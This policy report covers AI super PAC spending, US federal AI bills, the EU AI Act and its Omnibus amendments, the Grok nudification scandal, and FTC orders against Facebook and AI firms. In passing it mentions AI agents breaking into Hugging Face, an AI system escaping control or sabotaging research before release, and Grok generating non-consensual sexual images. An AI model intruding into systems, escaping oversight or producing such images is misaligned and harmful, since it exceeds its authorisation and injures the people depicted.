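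Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The $4.8 million alone exceeds the $3 million implied by Sledge's analysis for contested races, so either some of it was spent after his count or the ratings he used did not class the race as contested. Leading the Future spent a total of about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

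AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to a tracker that Stan cites. That is about $20 million more than The Intercept's total for the two networks. The tracker includes the final days of the campaign and may cover other groups, such as those that helped Bores. Some reports put the industry's election money in the hundreds of millions, but those figures can include unspent funds and state races. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

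Most Republicans that either side supported in close races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why wins and losses do not measure influence

A super PAC's win-loss record is a poor measure of its influence because the super PAC chooses its races. One that supported ten candidates in safe seats would probably win all ten, though they would have won without its help. Another that entered only close races might lose half of them and still have moved thousands of votes. The Republicans' losses in November are also hard to interpret, because Democrats did well nationally and many of these candidates might have lost whatever the AI industry had spent.

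Even if a candidate won because of the money, that would not prove the money changed policy, since donors tend to support people who already agree with them. To measure influence, a researcher would have to show that legislators voted differently, or dropped a bill, because of money they received or money they feared would be spent against them.

Safe seats can be a sensible investment. Sledge suggested in a podcast that the networks may want a few friends in Congress, since members who can stop a law are sometimes as useful as those who can pass one. A grateful committee chair can delay a bill for months without casting a vote. But this strategy suits only part of Leading the Future's agenda. Its friends in Congress can block federal rules, but state laws stay in force unless Congress passes a national override, which needs a majority in the House, normally 60 votes in the Senate and usually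 the president's signature.

The threat of spending can influence legislators more than the spending does. The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, provided the model in 2024 by building a large fund, attacking a few opponents and rewarding allies in both parties. Leading the Future's remaining $20 million would pay for only two campaigns as large as the one against Bores, but legislators do not know who the targets would be. Suppose 50 of them want to sponsor a strict AI bill and the network will attack two of the sponsors. Each has a 4 percent chance of being attacked if all 50 sign, but if only two sign, both will be attacked. Nobody wants to sign first, so the threat might stop the bill before the network spends anything.

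A threat that works without being carried out does not appear in election filings, which record only the money that groups spend. Bores described the spending as a venture capital investment whose returns could be in the trillions. For investors with stakes that large, even a small chance of blocking a costly rule could justify spending $100 million.

Some evidence also suggests that the threat is weak. In the month after the election, members of Congress published stronger AI bills than any before, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, co-sponsored the strictest. Public First may have helped by promising financial support to legislators whom the industry attacks, and voters' hostility to AI may have made an attack free publicity for its target. Nobody knows how many other members stayed silent, however, so the threat may still have deterred some.

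### Four proposals for federal enforcement

The three bills now in Congress would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require outsiders to evaluate AI companies' advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October 2026 after the company circulated it to lawmakers, would also put Commerce in charge but give it much less power.

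| Proposal | Who evaluates models | How the government can stop one | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (revised) | Independent verification organisations | It can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent verification organisations | It must approve a model before release | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
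| **SAFE AI Act** (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency order | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce must persuade a federal court | Overrides state frontier AI laws, and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

One important difference is what happens when officials are slow or unsure. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer can't release a model until the government approves it, so delay costs the developer money. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer can proceed while Commerce prepares its case. The other two bills fall between these, because the government has to intervene but can do so without first winning in court.

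The SAFE AI Act would give officials the widest powers. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and evaluators would test them before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because an AI system can escape or sabotage research before any customer has access to it. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. These powers come close to the legal speed limits Amodei has requested.

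In an announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" and promises civil penalties for violations. Maloy, her Republican co-sponsor, likes that it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. An appeal to states' rights can therefore win conservative support for a strict federal law, although Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to restrict state AI laws.

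The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. An agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards. But Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help in 2027, and a law passed early that year would not fully apply until the second half of 2028.

### Anthropic's draft

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Commerce would have to present its own detailed case to a federal court, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the judge would not have to defer to either. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft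 does not tell the judge to consider the harm of allowing the release.

Evaluators would need no licence and would not have to meet any government standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who also criticised the June draft, expects them to compete by offering companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If evaluators needed licences, a regulator could withdraw the licence of one that approved everything, although evaluators would still feel pressure to please the companies that choose whom to hire. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, and with state frontier laws displaced, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

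The draft does have strengths. Hashim prefers its provisions on company security to those in the July FRONTIER Act, and the draft also addresses models that escape their developer's control and AI that automates research. Court review also protects companies from officials who want to punish them for political reasons, a risk Anthropic named in its share-offering document. But a law could allow a brief emergency order and require prompt court review afterwards, which would protect the company without leaving a dangerous model available during the court case.

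Anthropic had supported SB 53 but said it would prefer a federal law, so proposing to replace SB 53 does not contradict its public position. Its draft goes beyond the California law by requiring outside evaluation, but it would also have stopped California from adopting anything stricter, just as the state was preparing to do so. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to the criticism by saying that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections.

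## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union passed a general AI law while the US Congress was still debating one. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. Companies could therefore try to influence the Act's text, then the guidance on complying with it, and later the dates its requirements would begin.

### The act's duties and fines

The act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways. It also regulates "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, law enforcement and border control, and AI that performs a safety function in a product such as a medical device. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

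The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) summarises the separate duties of developers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control. The act presumes that a model is in this advanced group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

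The maximum fines appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* (a copy of the amended text) and the European Commission's *Article 101*. The last column applies them to Meta, which reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025.

| Violation | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) | Maximum for Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover | $14.1 billion |
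| Duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3 percent | $6.0 billion |
| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3 percent | $6.0 billion |

Authorities must also weigh factors such as the gravity and duration of a violation, so an actual fine could be far smaller than the maximum. But the maximum fines are high enough to deter some violations. The hypothetical developer described earlier gains $200 million by skipping safety tests. If it were as large as Meta, a $6 billion fine would deter it as long as it thought the chance of having to pay was more than about 1 in 30.

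### Lobbying over general-purpose models

The Commission's first draft, in 2021, regulated AI by its use and contained little on general-purpose models. In September 2022, as legislators began to consider covering these models, OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper, which TIME magazine obtained and published the following June. OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed AI as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. OpenAI told TIME that it had commented at policymakers' request.

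Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act left out that amendment but gave developers of general-purpose models separate duties, so OpenAI avoided the high-risk label but would still be regulated. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI still operates there.

Mistral, a French start-up that trains its own models, wanted the act to regulate products but not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, campaigned against the draft while he advised Mistral and owned shares in it. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper taking much the same position. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would publish technical descriptions of their models and follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions.

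The similarity does not prove that Mistral changed the governments' minds. France and Germany also wanted domestic companies that could compete with American ones, and might have opposed the rules anyway. Birhane and colleagues included news coverage of these final negotiations in the sample they coded, but that coverage cannot settle the question either.

The agreement of December 2023 kept binding duties and fines for general-purpose models despite the three governments' opposition, but it reserved the heaviest duties for the most advanced models and let developers use codes of practice to show that they complied. Lobbying may explain part of this compromise. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which weakened its argument that lighter rules would protect an independent European competitor.

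### The code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from about a thousand participants. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced models. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that large developers got workshops with the drafters while other participants did not. This is evidence that large developers had access to the drafters, but it does not show what they changed in the code.

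Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Google signed despite similar worries about slower development, copyright and trade secrets. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

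Meta's complaint about uncertainty has some basis. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges in its recitals, or official reasons, that codes of practice have "limited legal effect". Authorities do not have to presume that a company following the code complies with the act. But a company that refuses to sign has the same duties and must find another way to show that it meets them. Signing may also reduce a fine, because the Commission must take commitments made in a code into account.

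### The call for a pause

On 3 July 2025, a week before the code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock". They wanted a two-year pause on the main duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were holding back European AI, and that a pause would give companies time to comply and legislators time to simplify the law.

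Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that there would be no pause. In November, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules after all, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final version entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun.

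| Duties | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | No change |

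The Omnibus also loosened some duties permanently. Companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, rather than ensure that staff understand it sufficiently. The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery from the act's main regime to separate machinery rules.

Other changes made the act stricter. The Omnibus banned AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. It also gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most AI products made by the company that developed the underlying model, and over AI that is part of a very large online platform. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the office can inspect these companies' premises. It can also fine a company that defies its decisions up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about $28 million a day for Meta. The National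 Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) therefore warns companies not to mistake the amendments for a broad pause.

### Industry influence or late standards

The official reason for the delay is that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. Standards translate a general duty, such as managing risk, into steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check. Without them, a hospital supplier or a maker of hiring software would have had to guess what an authority would accept. The authorities were late too. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about market surveillance.

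Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, reluctantly accepted this reasoning and supported the extension. "To be frank, my preference would have been no extension," he said in *Brussels bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps days before Pope Leo’s AI encyclical*, but he thought companies, citizens and authorities all needed certainty.

Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee writing the standards worked for companies or consultancies. Critics can argue that this helps industry influence how quickly the standards are written. But the committee needs people who understand the technology, and their employers' interests do not prove that they worked slowly on purpose.

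The companies got much of what their letter requested, with delays of 16 and 12 months instead of 24. But they got no delay for general-purpose models, so frontier developers gained less than companies that sell or use high-risk systems. The standards would probably have been late even without the letter, and that lateness alone could explain the postponement.

Late standards do not explain the permanent changes. Companies did not need a technical standard to teach employees about AI, for instance. According to the recitals, the original duty burdened smaller companies in particular, and the machinery change avoids two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes the machinery change to lobbying by German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, Siemens and ASML. A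 wiki is weak evidence, and overlapping rules are a real problem, but industry influence is more plausible here than for the delay.

### The Grok images

The ban on sexual images followed a scandal over Grok, the xAI chatbot that is part of Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate included images of people in swimwear and underwear as well as nudes.

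Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within weeks, after X promised safeguards. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and California's attorney general opened investigations, and the attorney general also ordered xAI to stop producing the illegal images. The Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms that allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

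During the Omnibus negotiations, Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reported that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women despite X's changes. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) described how an update to Grok's image-editing tools had created a loophole. Some people cite this loophole as a reason to monitor safety controls continuously. A test before release would not have caught a fault that a later update introduced.

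The scandal also exposed uncertainty about whether the AI Act already banned nudifying apps. In January, 57 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to confirm that it did, according to Sumsub's *EU Lawmakers Call to Confirm Ban on AI Nudifying Apps* (2026). Spain proposed adding an explicit ban. Comments published by the Council of the EU (2026) show that Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the Omnibus. Markéta Gregorová, a member of Parliament who worked on the law, expected the ban to cost most AI providers little because they already blocked such images. Most large companies therefore had little reason to oppose it.

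### The ban on nudification

Since 2 December 2026, the act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the law if it sells a system for either purpose, or if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. One isolated failure in a well-protected system probably would not break the law, but a chatbot probably would if it refused to undress someone when asked directly and then did so whenever the user rephrased the request.

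The ban on non-consensual images would have missed much of what Grok produced. The recitals exclude partially nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so the ban does not cover most images of adults in bikinis. Other laws, such as privacy laws, may still cover them.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU the day the ban took effect, according to research commissioned by Green members of Parliament. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be down. The ten sites had received more than six million visits from the EU in October. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the sites' operators had known about the ban for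 months.

Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that national authorities are the main enforcers against nudification sites. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of annual revenue, and for small companies the lower of the two applies. A site with €1 million in annual revenue could therefore owe at most €70,000. Authorities may also struggle to collect fines from operators abroad, as European data-protection regulators have with the American company Clearview AI.

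Pressure on larger companies may work better. The Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification tools. An app removed from app stores and barred from advertising on social media would lose many customers, even if nobody could find its owner.

### The AI Office's powers and their first uses

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now require a developer to provide documents, information and access to a model for evaluation. If an evaluation raises serious concern about large-scale risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Although these are formally requests,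 a developer that refuses one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

The Commission must tell the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response before imposing a fine, but it does not need a court's permission. The developer can appeal afterwards to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic's draft for the United States would instead put court review before the fine.

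The powers took effect shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to act on its own initiative. The office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed them on 1 September. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, while others concerned copyright and transparency and focused on companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the office or had not published summaries of their training content.

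Regnier, the spokesman who had ruled out a pause in 2025, told journalists on 11 September that developers should get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes him as saying that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. This was a warning, and the only reported uses of the new powers so far are requests for information.

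*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for using these powers had 36 people in July 2026. That is roughly one for each company that received a request in August, and each developer can assign many lawyers and engineers to its reply. The office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, and has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. The Omnibus requires the office to have adequate resources, but sets no budget or staffing level. It lets the office recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but the office first needs enough staff to prove a violation.

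## Facebook and the US Federal Trade Commission

Unlike the European Commission, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can usually seek a fine only from a company that has broken an earlier consent order. Facebook, now Meta, accepted such an order in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order almost from the start. The FTC has tried since 2023 to make the terms stricter but has not yet succeeded.

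### The 2012 order

The case began in 2011, when the FTC charged Facebook with eight counts of deceiving users about privacy. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) summarises several of them. Facebook allegedly made some users' lists of friends public although they had marked them as private. It allegedly told users that outside apps would see only the data they needed, when the apps could see nearly all of a user's data. It also allegedly broke promises to keep personal information from advertisers and to make people's photos inaccessible after they left Facebook.

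Facebook settled without admitting the allegations. The order barred it from misrepresenting how it protected or shared users' information, and required it to get users' express consent before sharing their data more widely than their privacy settings allowed. Facebook also had to run a comprehensive privacy programme and obtain an outside assessment of its privacy practices every two years for 20 years, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth.

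The FTC imposed no fine but warned that each future violation could cost Facebook up to $16,000, the Los Angeles Times reported in *FTC approves settlement with Facebook on user privacy*. The commissioners approved the order 3–1, with J. Thomas Rosch dissenting, according to the FTC, partly because Facebook still expressly denied liability. That denial would not help Facebook if it broke the order, because the government would have to prove only that Facebook had violated the order's terms to win a penalty, not that it had deceived anyone before 2012.

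### The Cambridge Analytica disclosures

Facebook's privacy settings had a gap that many users did not know about. If a user let only her friends see her posts and one of those friends installed an app, such as a quiz, the app's developer could collect her posts too, even if she had never used the app.

A personality quiz gathered data from about 87 million profiles in this way, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used the data to target advertisements. News organisations revealed this in March 2018, and the FTC confirmed within days that it was investigating. According to *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, by the privacy group EPIC, the FTC had not charged Facebook with any violation of the order in the previous six years, despite numerous complaints. EPIC had itself complained about the company.

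In July 2019, the FTC (2019) alleged that the violations began four months after the order became final. Facebook stopped telling users on its main privacy page that their friends' apps could receive their data, but it kept sharing the data. In 2014 it announced that it would stop sharing, but it let existing apps keep receiving the data for another year, and some until June 2018. The FTC also alleged that Facebook told tens of millions of people that facial recognition would be off unless they turned it on, when it was already on.

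The government turned these allegations into five counts of violating the order. Four concerned the ban on misleading users, and the fifth the duty to run a reasonable privacy programme, because Facebook was allegedly more lenient with app developers that brought in more money. Chopra describes internal documents under which apps that spent enough on advertising could keep collecting excessive data, while those that spent less would lose access. A sixth count alleged a new deception, that Facebook had collected phone numbers to secure people's accounts and then used them for advertising.

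The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's privacy practices under the FTC's order during much of this period. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra thought a for-profit firm may lack the right incentives to oversee the company that pays it. The assessments may also have been ineffective because an assessor learns little if it mostly accepts what managers tell it. Both problems could arise if AI developers choose and pay their own auditors.

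### The size of the penalty

The government explained the $5 billion penalty in its *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019), which asked a federal court to approve the settlement. People had viewed Facebook pages containing the allegedly deceptive statements roughly 900 million times. The FTC treated each view as one violation, so the penalty came to about $5.56 per violation.

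By then the legal maximum had risen to $42,530 per violation, or about $38 trillion for 900 million violations. No court would have ordered that, because judges weigh the harm to the public, the company's gains, good or bad faith and ability to pay, and the need to uphold the FTC's authority. Still, this way of counting shows how an order can increase an AI developer's potential penalties. If a developer under an order made one false claim about its safety tests, the government could try to count every view of the claim as a violation.

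The penalty equalled about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, or 33 days' worth. It was nearly a quarter of that year's after-tax profit, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020). In 2019 revenue grew to $70.7 billion, and Facebook still made a profit of $18.5 billion after the penalty.

Facebook's share price rose when news of the penalty leaked in July 2019, MIT Technology Review reported. Shares opened lower the following Monday, according to Axios' *Facebook shareholders breathe sigh of relief on $5 billion FTC fine* (2019). Facebook had told investors in April to expect a loss of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the price already reflected much of the cost. Critics took the rise as proof that the penalty was too small, but it suggests mainly that investors had feared something worse, such as limits on the advertising business.

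### What the new order required

The 2019 order, which also lasts 20 years, was meant to change who made decisions about privacy. Facebook had to create a privacy committee of independent directors. Only that committee could remove the compliance officers who ran the privacy programme. Removing a committee member required two-thirds of shareholders' votes, slightly more than the nearly 60 percent that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controlled.

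Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the privacy programme complied with the order, and every year that the whole company did. He could face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification. Before launching or changing any product, Facebook had to review the privacy risks and record its decisions. It also had to report incidents affecting 500 or more users within 30 days of discovering them.

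The assessor now had to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on managers' statements. Facebook still chose the candidate, but the FTC could approve or remove the assessor, which addressed one probable weakness of the earlier assessments. The FTC could also demand evidence from Facebook using the same tools that parties have in a lawsuit, so it depended less on the assessor.

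### The dissents

The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the two Democrats, voted against it.

Chopra argued that Facebook broke the order because it made money by collecting data and using it to influence people's behavior, and that the settlement did not change this business model. For example, Facebook was planning to connect Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram, and the new order required it to document the risks but not to reduce them or ask users for consent. Chopra compared this to letting carmakers document the pros and cons of seat belts instead of requiring them to install seat belts. Slaughter also doubted that the order would have "a meaningful disciplining effect", according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

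Chopra also thought that Facebook's gain was probably well above the $5 billion penalty. In 2012, Google paid $22.5 million for breaking its own FTC order, more than five times the $4 million that the FTC estimated it had earned from the violation. By the same ratio, a $5 billion penalty would correspond to a gain of about $890 million, or 1.6 percent of Facebook's revenue in 2018 alone. Neither Chopra nor the majority gave a calculation of Facebook's gain, and without an estimate nobody can tell whether the penalty was large enough to deter a company that also had a good chance of escaping one.

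Both dissenters objected to the release, the part of a settlement in which the government gives up claims. The release covered every violation of the 2012 order, including any the FTC had not discovered, and protected Facebook's officers and directors as well as the company. Slaughter called it "unjustified by [the FTC's] investigation", according to Law & Crime. Chopra noted that the majority cited no sworn testimony from Zuckerberg, although officers must take all reasonable steps to make sure their company obeys an order. The FTC did charge Alexander Nix, the former chief executive of Cambridge Analytica. Chopra feared that large companies would learn to buy immunity that small ones could not afford.

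The release of unknown violations is the hardest part to defend, because it rewards a company for hiding them. The government answered that the FTC knew of no other violations of the general ban on deception and could still bring a case over any it discovered later. But the FTC could not bring a case over hidden violations of the 2012 order.

### What the FTC might have won at trial

In *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, Wilson (2019) defended the settlement for the majority. She said the FTC had no legal authority to remove Zuckerberg, so it had placed "speed bumps" in his way. She added that any remedy had to relate to the violations in the complaint. In her view, Congress should decide what data companies may collect and should let the FTC fine them for a first privacy violation.

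The majority could also point out that the previous record for an FTC case was $168 million, which the government won from the satellite television company Dish Network after a hard-fought trial. In April 2020 Judge Timothy Kelly approved the Facebook settlement and accepted that a trial would probably not have won more. He called the allegations "stunning", but he only had to decide whether the settlement was reasonable, not whether it was the best available. He warned that he might show less deference if the FTC accused Facebook again, according to EPIC's *Court Approves FTC-Facebook Deal, But Says Data Protection Laws Need Updating* (2020).

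A trial in New Mexico has since weakened the majority's argument. The state sued Meta under its own consumer law, which allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation even if the company is not under an order. In September 2026 a jury found about 43.9 million violations, and in October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026).

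| Case | Violations | Penalty | Per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's Digest (court ruling, 1981) | 17.9 million | $1.75 million | $0.10 |
| Dish Network (court ruling, 2017) | 66 million | $168 million | $2.54 |
| Facebook and the FTC (settlement, 2019) | About 900 million alleged | $5 billion | $5.56 |
| Meta and New Mexico (court ruling, 2026) | 43.9 million | $25 billion | $570 |

Mathew could have ordered Facebook to pay nearly $219.5 billion. He relied on 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years, and found that Facebook had continued to make promises that its own employees warned it could not keep. After the scandal, Facebook had promised to tell people when apps misused their data, but it notified them about only two apps out of thousands.

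Meta had asked the judge to limit the penalty to $3.45 billion, arguing that a huge fine would be unconstitutional and that the state had not shown that any New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the ruling made it "all but impossible to do business" in the state, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). Meta plans to appeal, which could take three or four years, while interest adds about $10.3 million a day.

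The judgment shows that a court may order far more than the earlier federal cases suggested, but it does not prove that the FTC could have won more in 2019. New Mexico used a different law, its case covered statements about misinformation and hate speech as well as privacy, and it could still lose on appeal. The judgment also shows how much a company can save by settling, since Meta paid 46 other states and two territories $459 million in total, an average of under $10 million each.

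### The attempt to tighten the order

Chopra argued in 2019 that the FTC could itself reopen the 2012 order and add real limits on data collection. In 2023 the agency tried this with the newer order. It accused Meta of breaking the terms again and proposed to bar the company from profiting from data on users under 18 and to limit its use of facial recognition. The FTC also alleged that faults in a messaging app for children had violated a law on parental consent, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*.

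Meta disputed the allegations and argued that the FTC could not rewrite the settlement without a court. Judge Kelly ruled that he had no continuing authority over the FTC's order. Meta then filed another lawsuit, and a judge refused to halt the FTC's proceeding, according to The Record's *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*. In January 2025 the commissioners decided that they had the power to change the order. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson agreed with only part of the reasoning.

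In May an appeals court revived Meta's challenge and sent it back to Kelly, and in July the FTC put its own proceeding on hold. The government still claims the power to modify the order. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the government told the court Meta had settled under a law that lets the FTC modify its orders, with judges reviewing the changes afterwards. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta argues in court that only the federal judge, not the FTC, has authority over the settlement.

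The proposed limits have therefore still not taken effect, more than three years after the FTC announced them. A similar dispute with an AI developer could outlast several generations of its models, so the FTC would need to write terms that would still make sense for systems built after the company signed.

### Orders against AI companies

The FTC has used consent orders against several companies that sell or use AI, besides those it told to delete their models. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after the chain's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming without evidence that its service matched a human lawyer.

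The FTC has also withdrawn an AI order. Rytr sold a writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information, and in 2024 the FTC ordered it not to offer any service for generating reviews. Ferguson dissented, partly because the tool also had legitimate uses. In December 2025, when Ferguson was chairman, the FTC cancelled the order. It said the original complaint had not shown a violation of the law and the order burdened AI innovation. In his AI Action Plan that summer, President Trump had told the agency to review past orders for such burdens.

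The withdrawal may have been right on the facts, since a tool that can write fake reviews can also help people write real ones. But it removed the threat of a penalty for breaking the order, 19 years before the order would normally have expired. An AI company that dislikes its consent order can therefore fight it in court or lobby a new administration to cancel it.

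## Clearview AI and fines that cross borders

Facebook paid its $5 billion penalty, but Clearview AI, a New York company that sells a face-search tool, has reportedly paid none of the fines that four EU countries have imposed on it since 2022. Lawsuits in the United States have changed Clearview's business more than the fines have, though a class action has not yet won any money for the people in its database.

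### How the search works and why it broke the law

Clearview's software copies photographs of faces from public web pages, including social media. It converts each face into a list of numbers describing its geometry, and photographs of the same person produce similar lists. When a customer uploads a picture of a stranger, the software returns the closest matches with links to the original pages. In the US appeals court opinion *In re: Clearview AI*, Hamilton (2026) observes that these pages can reveal a person's name, relationships, politics and religion. The Dutch regulator put the database at more than 30 billion photographs in 2024, according to Hunton's *Dutch regulator fines Clearview AI 30.5 million euros*. National Law Review's *First BIPA litigation class members receive equity Clearview AI* later put it at more than 60 billion.

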